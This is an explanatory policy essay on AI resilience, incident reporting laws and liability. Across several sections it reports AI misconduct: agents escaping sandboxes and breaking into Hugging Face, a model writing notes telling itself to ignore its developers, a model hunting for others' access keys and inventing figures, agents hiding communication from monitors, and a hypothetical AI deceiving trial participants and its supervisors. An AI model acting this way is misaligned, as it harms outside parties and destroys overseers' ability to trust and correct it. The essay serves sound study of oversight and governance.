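In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Suppose the AI company's plan relies on the cloud provider to shut down rented servers within an hour if a copy is found on them, but the provider's plan is to wait for a court order after any report of a dangerous program. Each plan looks reasonable alone, and only a reviewer who reads both would see that they conflict. The company and the provider could then agree on an emergency procedure before they need it.

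Mengesha gives several precedents for agreeing in advance on how to communicate in a crisis. The International Health Regulations require countries to report possible health emergencies within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so that countries don't have to argue about terms during a crisis. But countries have been slow to build the capacity that the health regulations require, so agreeing to a procedure doesn't ensure that they can follow it.

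AI is harder to plan for. A disease outbreak is usually recognisable as one, while an AI failure may begin as a computer fault and become a safety problem in a biology laboratory. The older systems also developed over decades of experience, which AI governance may not have. Mengesha therefore proposes starting small, with a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. One country or two allies could set this up, and others could join later.

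The best experimental support Mengesha cites comes from climate change games in which players must jointly pay enough to avoid a disaster. When the players did not know exactly how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to each player's doubt about what the others would do. A registry could reduce that doubt, but it could not identify where the danger begins, which is what the players did not know. The games are therefore weaker evidence for the registry than for the problem it is meant to solve.

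Mengesha also lists ways the registry could fail. The panel may choose the wrong scenarios, or companies may influence the choice. An organisation may file an impressive plan that it cannot or does not mean to carry out. And people may believe they are prepared because a plan exists, as a utility might after buying pumps that nobody has switched on. Drills are the best protection against this, since they test whether people can carry out the plan. No plan will match a truly unforeseen accident, but participants can reuse the contacts and procedures, such as who may order a shutdown and how to get a message to the right person quickly.

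### Why too little money goes to resilience

Organisations often have no incentive to pay individually for a measure that protects all of them. Suppose that a cloud provider could keep an emergency team ready for $10 million a year, and that this would reduce expected losses by $50 million, spread evenly over 100 organisations including the provider. The group would gain $40 million overall, but the provider's share of the benefit is only $500,000, so it would lose $9.5 million by paying for the team alone. If all 100 split the cost equally, each would pay $100,000 and avoid $500,000 in expected losses. But each would gain more by letting the other 99 pay.

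Economists call this a public good problem, and Mengesha sees it as the main reason for the lack of investment, though there are others. Companies gain customers by releasing products first, but they may never be able to show what they gained by preparing for a crisis. Managers also like to keep their discretion, and a published trigger limits it. Warning systems need funding every year, and without it they are reduced to occasional checks that don't give warning in time.

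To change the calculation, the registry might reward organisations that have better plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or the chance to win government contracts. Some organisations might also deposit a bond, which they would lose if a trigger occurred and they did nothing. In the example above, the rewards would have to be worth more than $9.5 million a year to the cloud provider, so most of the cost would fall back on the public. Mengesha's argument that a voluntary version is better than none is therefore easiest to accept for cheap steps, such as exchanging plans, and hardest for standby teams and spare equipment.

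Governments can pay for resilience directly. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of the American defence and health research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks because they expected the spread of AI that finds software flaws. This fits Wildavsky's conditions for anticipation well, since the agencies could predict the capability and knew that repairing the flaws would help. For comparison, Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, with most of the rest spent on reducing emissions.

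An equivalent share for AI would be hard to calculate. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the best defences against AI-assisted attacks are improved versions of existing ones, money for hospital backups, disease monitoring or software repair makes a country more resilient to AI, even if the budget doesn't label it as AI spending. A government can also label spending it had already planned as "resilience". A more useful test than spending is whether an agency can restore a particular service within a stated time, and whether it has tried.

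In a 2026 diagram of the field, Mengesha marks incident response and repairs by developers as less developed than prevention, and society-wide crisis management as among the weakest areas. Mengesha writes that proposals for coordination are sparse.

### Losses that nobody can recover from

The strongest objection to resilience as a general strategy is that trial and error works only if someone survives the error to learn from it. Supporters of resilience raise this objection as well as critics. Kolt imagines attackers who exploit a flaw in the AI that controls air traffic, cause deaths on the scale of the September 2001 attacks or worse, and set off a war. No compensation could make up for that, so Kolt concludes that the only appropriate course is to try to prevent it. Short made the same point in 1990 about the natural environment, which might be damaged beyond recovery.

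To apply the objection to the earlier example, suppose that the network of agents also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs $10 trillion and leaves nobody able to recover. The expected loss from that disaster is $1 billion a year, five times the expected loss from all the ordinary failures. The recovery plan would not reduce that loss. A preventive measure that made the disaster a tenth less likely would save $100 million a year, more than the $80 million that the recovery plan saves before costs.

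Expected loss understates the problem because it is an average over many trials. It suits an insurer with thousands of customers, but a society that loses everything in year three doesn't get the average. Kolt therefore recommends maximin for dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. Under this rule, governments choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. The lawyer Cass Sunstein, whose account Kolt follows, thinks maximin is generally a bad guide to policy but useful in such cases. If governments applied it too widely, any sufficiently frightening story would determine policy, including stories about the disasters that might follow from doing without AI.

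Mengesha accepts the objection for the worst cases, writing that prevention still has the higher expected value for existential risk. The argument for the registry is that once developers have taken the most effective precautions, additional money may achieve more if spent preparing for the failures that remain. Mengesha adds that even prevention that works 99% of the time would probably not contain every failure. That is true, but it supports resilience only for failures that leave someone able to respond. If a failure would leave no one able to respond, the remaining 1% is a reason for more prevention or for not building the system.

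A better reply is that many disasters begin as something smaller. In the example, a failure happens in 2% of years. If one failure in 200 grows into the irrecoverable disaster, the yearly chance of that disaster is 2% × 1/200, or the 1 in 10,000 assumed above. An emergency team that stopped half of those failures from growing would halve the chance of disaster and save $500 million a year. Resilience to small failures therefore helps prevent large ones. Bernardi and colleagues make a similar point about jobs. A government can help workers in the early stages of automation, but if it waits, it may be unable to repair the instability that follows.

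This reply works only where the containment condition holds, and that condition could fail if a harm spreads in minutes or an AI hides what it is doing. Bernardi and colleagues propose that when AI systems have gained harmful control over important decisions, government agencies should remove them from power, much as antitrust agencies act against companies. That works only while the agencies still have more power than the systems.

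Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the irrecoverable case deserves so much weight. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its probability might be zero and that research could settle the question. They expect a dangerous system to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones. For example, an AI that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would lose that job and never run a factory. One objection is that an AI might behave well until it has power. They reply that detecting deception is an engineering problem that AI can help solve, and that stronger cyber defences and protected infrastructure would limit a misaligned AI as well as a criminal.

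That last point is a good reason to build the defences in any case. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, likewise found that risk analysis and resilience are about equally suitable for such threats, so the possibility of catastrophe is not by itself a reason to abandon resilience. But Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth group of measures, which asks governments to be ready to change course if AI develops unexpectedly, has a special difficulty. A government can withdraw a subsidy or reorganise its regulators, but it cannot recall a published model, because anyone may have kept a copy. Wildavsky's method therefore does not suit the release of a powerful model to everyone, because it depends on small trials that people can stop.

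## Incident reporting and investigation

Trial and error improves safety only if people learn about the errors. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) draw on normal accident theory to argue that if severe incidents are inevitable over time in complex systems, and audits before release may miss some of the causes, governments also need a way to learn from what goes wrong afterwards. They define an incident as any event that harmed, or could have harmed, people, property or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

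### The learning loop

A report does nothing by itself. It is one of five steps that turn a failure in one place into a change somewhere else, and any of the five can break:

1. Someone notices the event. Nobody does if the harm looks like normal operation, as when the healthcare model underestimated Black patients' needs.
2. That person reports it. Fear of blame may stop them, or their employer may want to keep the details of its AI secret.
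3. Somebody competent investigates. Before Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had more reports than it could analyse.
4. The investigators share what they found. The engineers' warnings after Davis-Besse never reached Three Mile Island.
5. Organisations change what they do. The second Tesla to drive under a truck did so three years after the first.

An incident leads to a change only if all five steps work. Suppose, for illustration, that each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others. Then only 33% of incidents lead to a change (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If people report just 20% of the incidents they notice, the figure drops to 8%. A law that made them report everything they notice would raise it to 41%, but most incidents would still not lead to a change.

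For AI, all five steps look weak. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts, some of them from frontier AI companies, at the December 2025 Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law, in London. Participants thought that AI incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, and that companies have little reason to disclose them. Investigators often can't tell which system was involved, how it had been modified or where else it is running. Contracts usually stop the developer, who knows the model, and the customer, who sees the harm, from exchanging data. Companies also worry that sharing safety information with competitors could break antitrust law, and many have untested response plans. The Future Society does not present these opinions as a consensus.

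### What aviation does

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It chose the space agency NASA, which has no power over airlines or pilots, to run it. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of things that went wrong. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details, then put the accounts in a database that anyone can search. Someone who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended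 licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes, deliberate violations or actual accidents.

Wei and Heim call NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System the gold standard for voluntary reporting systems not run by a regulator. They say reporters trust it largely because NASA has no power over them. They add that a regulator may have a reason not to look for reports, since a long list of incidents can make it look bad.

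In the United States, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates the accidents themselves. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, which the FAA may decline, but it cannot make rules or fine anyone. The separation matters because a bad rule or a poor inspection may have contributed to the accident, and a regulator is poorly placed to find its own failures. Airlines and manufacturers can take part in the investigation, and Wei and Heim think access to the information makes them more willing to do so.

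AI has no such body. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI allowed outside researchers to study its agents' attack on another company in July 2026, but the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

Aviation can achieve very high reporting rates. One study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of the reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7%. Overlapping channels help, but people also recognise a bird strike almost automatically, which makes a high reporting rate easier to achieve.

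### Seven choices for an AI system

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pharmaceuticals, railways and dams, and reduced the design of a reporting system to seven choices. The right-hand column shows how aviation's system fits these choices.

| Choice | Options | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Learning, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
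| **Who reports, and to whom** | Users, victims, employees, companies or outsiders, to a regulator or another body | Aviation staff, to NASA |
| **Type of incident** | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| **How far the risk has developed** | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
| **Enforcement** | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary |
| **Reporter's identity** | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes it |
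| **What happens next** | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing |

As an example of the fourth choice, an agent that has permission to delete customer records, though its job never requires it, is a hazard. When the company connects the agent to its live database, the hazard becomes a situation. If the agent sends a delete command and another program blocks it, that is a near miss, and if the command goes through, it is harm. A system that collects only reports of harm would have no report about this agent until it had deleted records.

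Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability constrains most other design choices. A programmer who has given an agent too much access is unlikely to report it to an office that might fine the company. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both goals, and suggest that a government that wants both may need two systems. Experts at the Athens Roundtable similarly recommended compulsory reporting for severe incidents and a voluntary channel for near misses. They expected compulsory reporting to produce poor reports that companies file only to comply, and voluntary reporting to miss serious harms. Blame-free reporting also conflicts with victims' right to sue, since a candid report can become evidence in court.

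Wei and Heim also stress that many people may each hold part of the information about an incident. Their model is pesticide reporting, in which farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, hospitals and several government agencies all report, because the harm appears far from the company that made the chemical. Similarly, only a parent or doctor may notice that a chatbot gave a depressed teenager bad advice, because the conversation may look ordinary to the developer.

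Volunteers have filled part of the gap with projects such as the AI Incident Database, which collect and publish cases submitted by the public. Wei and Heim call these good first steps, but most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and the entries often lack the information engineers need to prevent a repeat. The American directory of dam incidents is more useful because federal agencies, dam engineers and private collectors all contribute material.

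Some AI incidents also fit more than one of the types that Wei and Heim distinguish. Wei and Heim say that sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning, whereas sharing details of security flaws carries risks. When an agent escapes a test environment through an unknown software flaw, a report that would help other developers contain their agents would also help attackers exploit the flaw.

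### The rules in Europe, California and New York

In November 2025 Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York and Illinois have since passed laws. The Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national regulators. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets specific deadlines for these developers. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen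 for other serious harm.

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives its deadlines and fines. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes in detail.

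| | EU (general-purpose models) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| **What** | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disrupted infrastructure | "Critical safety incidents", mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | "Critical safety incidents", defined in similar terms |
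| **How fast** | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| **To whom** | The Commission's AI Office | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new state office called DIGIT |
| **Largest fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
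| **Status** | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the deadlines, which are 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Under New York's RAISE Act, a catastrophic risk means more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if somebody dies or is injured as a result. California's SB 53 is similar, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it excludes safety evaluations of the kind in which OpenAI's agents escaped. Mission Local describes one category that doesn't depend on injury, in which a model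 dangerously deceives people outside an evaluation.

The American laws mostly require reports only at the last stage of Wei and Heim's scale, when harm has occurred. Under that standard, nobody would have had to report the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, which caused no harm but was the best available warning of Three Mile Island. New York's legislature considered going further, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, described a version of the bill that could cover events before they caused harm.

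One part of SB 53 does begin earlier. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally (quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). A developer could describe a near miss in the summary, but this duty covers its risk assessments, not particular events.

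*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's SB 53 on the grounds that the state should make companies produce evidence first, since regulating too early may lock in bad policy and waiting too long leaves people exposed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right place to start. The argument is sound as long as the government gets the evidence, but the Carnegie report says California still has work to do to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

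Most of the reports that are filed will not be public. New York's are exempt from its public records law. Reports to California's portal, which also accepts them from members of the public, are confidential, though the office must report on the incidents to the legislature and the governor starting in 2027. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps attackers from learning about software flaws, but it leaves the fourth step of the loop to a few officials. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could at least exchange reports with one another through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

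### What reporting has produced

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Mission Local adds that SB 53 did not cover several other incidents either, including unauthorised access to outside companies' systems by models from Anthropic and Meta.

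The public learned about the incidents in other ways. Hugging Face detected the intruders, shut them out and announced the breach before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests. Reuters journalists linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI published other cases itself.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself in summaries of its own work, including some to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model looked for other people's access keys on a public code-sharing site, tried disposable email accounts, and then made up the earnings figures it had failed to find. Agents in supposedly separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board. The earliest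 incident happened the previous October, eleven months before OpenAI told anyone outside the company.

OpenAI also announced a procedure that lets any employee flag a case to the safety and alignment teams. The company promises to publish within six business days if the case is ready, within twelve if it needs a minor investigation, and later if it is complex or involves other companies. An employee whose objection fails can take it to senior management. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standard for disclosure.

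This covers far more than SB 53 does, since none of the six incidents seems to have injured anybody. But it is weaker than aviation's system, as Wei and Heim's review would predict. Employees decide whether to publish news that would embarrass their own company, and OpenAI says that legal and security obligations can delay the details.

The attack still led to the August hearing, an investigation by California's attorney general and calls from OpenAI itself for a stronger SB 53. In November state officials proposed wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but the legislature has not yet acted on the proposal. This one well-publicised failure did more for incident reporting than the reporting law had, and it became public because the victim was a technology company that could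 recognise the attack.

### The "tens of thousands" of incidents

In *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios on 26 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of AI incidents. This is the largest figure published so far, and Mills does not name the sources. An OpenAI spokesperson commented for the article on the company's decision to pause training of its most capable models, but did not confirm the number.

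The count covers events in which a frontier model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These steps include bypassing safeguards, creating message boards, hijacking websites, avoiding monitors and escaping from sandboxes (sealed test environments). Failed attempts also count. Some events happened in real use and others in internal tests, including tests where staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Most had caused no known real-world harm.

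The total is therefore a count of behaviour, and it covers every level from hazard to harm. A rough calculation shows how it could be so large. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs of an experiment in which escaping was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts, and 20,000 attempts would take about 1.3 million runs. Mills's sources said that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. With other kinds of behaviour included, a total in the tens of thousands is quite believable and does not imply tens of thousands of accidents.

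The same arithmetic makes the total number of incidents a poor measure of danger. A company could halve its count by running half as many tests. A regulator who ranked developers by number of incidents would reward the one that searched least thoroughly, the opposite of what aviation achieved. The number of incidents per thousand runs of an agreed test would be more useful, though a model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test would distort that too.

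The figure does show how much work the third step would involve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not make sense of 2,000 reports a year, and those described machines whose workings engineers understood. Tens of thousands of odd events in a few months would overwhelm any office of ordinary size. New York's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Somebody will have to decide which events to investigate, and a high legal threshold is one crude way of deciding.

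### Near misses that nobody recognises

Maas doubted in 2018 that operators would recognise an AI near miss. When two aircraft pass too close to each other, the distance between them can be measured, but an AI system that nearly causes a disaster may produce the same sort of output as one that is working well.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that Maas was partly right. An agent that reaches the internet from a sealed sandbox produces network traffic where there should be none, and people could read the 27 altered summaries. But a made-up earnings figure looks real until somebody checks it, and the healthcare model's scores looked normal until somebody compared them with patients' actual illnesses. Reporting will probably work better for agents that break out of their limits than for models that make errors nobody notices, so a database of reports would underrepresent those errors.

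Perrow's theory also suggests that a report on one normal accident may do little to prevent the next, which will combine different failures. Wei and Heim do not discuss this problem. But three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before, and reports can help eliminate known failures, leaving fewer to combine. Reports help most with component failures, which recur. Many security experts told Axios that basic controls could have prevented many of the AI incidents. If they are right, those incidents belong in this category.

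Sagan's point that people protecting their reputations distort what an organisation learns applies even to events that everyone has noticed, and AI companies also have reputations to protect. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, caused by unusual testing of an unreleased model. They may be right, but that conclusion also requires the least of the company, and an investigator chosen by the company and working within agreed limits is badly placed to test it.

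OpenAI's recent conduct counts somewhat against Sagan's argument. It disclosed incidents that no outsider seems to have discovered, and it paused the training of its most capable models. But it did so under intense public scrutiny, and Sagan's cases are a reason to watch what happens to the disclosures when that attention fades.

### Reporting a problem and being able to stop it

Hugging Face's attackers carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. If the attack had been reportable, New York would have allowed three days to report it and California fifteen. Under the containment condition, both deadlines are far too long to help stop an attack that fast. They make sense for learning from a failure and warning other companies about it once it is over.

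An official who learns of a danger in time may still have no power to act on it. Before SB 53, the governor vetoed a bill that required developers to be able to shut down their models. To get SB 53 passed, its author left that requirement out. The Future Society's experts said that in several countries, government AI safety institutes have expertise but no enforcement powers, and depend on companies' goodwill for access to new models. Regulators there have enforcement powers but often lack the staff to interpret what companies tell them. The Future Society concludes that without enforcement, reporting rules document incidents faster but don't prevent them. It suspects that for the most serious accidents, detecting and then responding may be the wrong approach, however fast the detection.

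Knowing the cause may not provide a remedy either. After the crash at Dulles, airlines and controllers could correct the instructions for the approach. A developer who learns that a model hides its mistakes can retrain it and add monitors, but can't be sure that the behaviour is gone or that the next model won't find another way to hide them. Chen of OpenAI said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to scale responsibly at maximum speed. AI executives told Mills that models often get past safeguards using techniques that may never have occurred to a person, which makes it impossible to write a complete list of forbidden actions.

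California's November proposals would require developers to prepare verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. To use that power in time, the state would need to hear about the emergency quickly. The existing 24-hour reporting rule applies only when death or serious injury is imminent, so the Office of Emergency Services might not hear of any other emergency until two weeks after it began.

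## Liability and insurance when accidents cannot be ruled out

In most lawsuits about harm, courts ask whether the defendant was negligent, meaning that they caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. If a court accepts that an AI accident was normal in Perrow's strict sense, so that no carelessness caused it, the developer owes nothing under this standard and the victims bear the loss, even if they never used the product.

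### Careful companies and unpaid victims

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives it as B < P × L. A company that skips a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). If the precaution would make the harm less likely without ruling it out, P is the reduction in probability.

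Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's AI agents have a 2% chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage to outsiders. A monitoring system that costs $4 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. This reduces expected damage by $10 million a year, so the Hand rule requires the system. A second system would cut the chance to 0.5% and reduce expected damage by another $5 million a year, but it costs $15 million a year, so the rule does not require it. A company that buys only the first system has taken the care the rule requires, so if an accident happens anyway, the victims bear the $1 billion loss themselves.

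Under strict liability, which is legal responsibility for harm whether or not reasonable care was taken, the company would have to pay for the harm its AI agents cause. It still would not buy the $15 million safety system, because the system costs more than it would save. But it might stop running the agents if they earn only $6 million a year, since they cause expected harm of $10 million a year. Under negligence, the company would keep the $6 million and the public would bear the $10 million in harm.

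Economists distinguish between care and activity. A driver's care is how cautiously they drive each mile, and their activity is how many miles they drive. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a court hearing a negligence case about a car crash asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Courts are likewise unlikely to ask whether a company should have trained an AI model at all.

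Perrow's theory is about the risk that remains after people have taken care, so the amount of activity matters most. Strict liability gives a company a financial reason to abandon a system that does more harm than good, without a government having to decide which systems those are.

American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, and to people who keep tigers. Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier models the same way. Under the legal test, which Weil quotes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the activity must create a significant risk of physical harm "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors", which is close to Perrow's idea of a system whose accidents are normal. The activity must also be uncommon. Asking a chatbot for advice is now common, so a court could apply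 the doctrine more easily to the few companies that train frontier models than to their customers.

Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, which would make developers pay for misuse they could not control and could stop people from publishing models. Htin also thinks strict liability suits finished products better than AI systems that change after release, and notes that courts have tended to apply it while a technology's risks are unknown, then move towards negligence as people learn to manage them. That history supports strict liability more than negligence for now, since nobody yet knows how to manage the risks of frontier models.

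Weil responds to the worry about innovation in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) by arguing that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. If AI brings benefits that its developers cannot charge for, a government can subsidise those benefits directly. Strict liability also rewards companies for inventing new safety methods, while negligence requires only established ones. Geistfeld objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability for businesses could harm the people it is meant to protect by raising the cost of insuring against injury.

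### When the harm is larger than the company

Strict liability works only if the developer can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets releases a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so it expects to pay only $10 million. A $50 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth its cost to society but not to the developer. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof".

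Making the potential harm ten times larger would not change the company's calculation, because the company would be bankrupt either way. In the worst cases, such as human extinction, there would be no court to hear a claim.

Weil proposes to collect the missing $90 million through lawsuits over smaller accidents. If an AI system does harm that a company can pay for, and the accident could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Weil calls such accidents near misses or "warning shots". "Near miss" is broader here than in aviation, because somebody has to suffer harm before anyone can sue.

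Suppose the model also has a 5% chance of causing a near miss. Punitive damages of $1.8 billion would then make up the shortfall, since 5% of $1.8 billion is $90 million. The company can afford that, so its expected payments now match the harm it expects to cause. The method depends on near misses being fairly common:

| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed | Could a company with $10 billion pay? |
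|---|---|---|
| 50% | $180 million | Yes |
| 5% | $1.8 billion | Yes |
| 0.9% | $10 billion | Only just |
| 0.5% | $18 billion | No |

In this example, near misses must be at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe. Weil accepts this limit. If there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times larger than anyone could insure. With only 10, punitive damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks.

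### Calculating damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would award each participant $20 million on top of the $100,000.

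The general formula is in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected harm for which nobody could ever collect damages. CP is the harm to this plaintiff, and CT is the total harm the company could have expected to pay for. The last fraction depends on how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. EP is how much the catastrophic risk falls when the company takes precautions against injuries like the plaintiff's, and EA is the average of that figure over all the injuries the company might have to pay for.

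The formula includes that fraction because a company might otherwise prevent only the warning shots. For example, it could train a model not to deceive trial participants but leave it just as likely to deceive its supervisors when more was at stake. A commenter raised this concern about *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and Weil agreed that the danger was real and that the formula should therefore weight this factor heavily.

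In the earlier example, N is $90 million. If the near miss hurts one person and does $20 million of harm, the harm expected beforehand, CT, is 5% of that, or $1 million. The formula gives $90 million × 20, or $1.8 billion, as it should. But Weil suggests that a jury could instead base CT on the harm the system actually did. CT would be $20 million and the award only $90 million. The company would expect to pay 5% of that, or $4.5 million, so it still wouldn't pay for most of the risk. The clinical trial award has the same weakness, because $2 billion is enough only if a failure of that kind was almost certain.

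N is the hardest figure to estimate. Weil proposes that experts list the ways the model could cause a catastrophe and test, for each one, whether the model is able to do it and how likely it would be to do it if able. Multiplying these chances by the harm and adding up the results gives a minimum for N. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer should have seen it when releasing the model, although the accident itself may show what the developer ought to have known. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil expected each side to bring its own experts, as in other trials.

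One expert could put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and the other at 1%, in which case the award in the example would be $180 million by the first estimate and $18 billion by the second. Tests can also mislead if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of how large that risk is, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how a particular system failed. This is a fair reply to supporters of regulation, but a regulator who sets a safety rule does not have to defend a single dollar figure.

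Weil also argues that jury awards need not be accurate as long as the errors balance out. That would be true if companies could pay any award. Suppose the right award is $8 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $15 billion. The average award is correct, but a company with $10 billion would pay either $1 billion or $10 billion, an average of $5.5 billion. Because bankruptcy reduces only what companies pay on high awards, even unbiased juries would deter too little.

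Trout adds, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), that smaller accidents related to the worst risks may be hard to find, and that a company may get more for its money from good lawyers than from safety research. Perrow's theory supports the first point, because each normal accident combines failures in its own way. Current law is also an obstacle. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, are reluctant to make them many times larger than the actual harm, and have never based them on harm that did not happen. Weil therefore thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt the proposal. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he suggests paying part of the damages into an AI safety fund.

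### Insurance as a private regulator

A law could also require developers to buy insurance, so that they pay for the risk every year whether or not a near miss happens. In theory the premium creates the same incentive as the Hand rule, because a company will buy a safety measure if it lowers the premium by more than the measure costs. Trout thinks compulsory insurance would also correct for a bias in who leads the industry, since the developers who get furthest are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger. A premium would make them act on the insurer's estimate instead.

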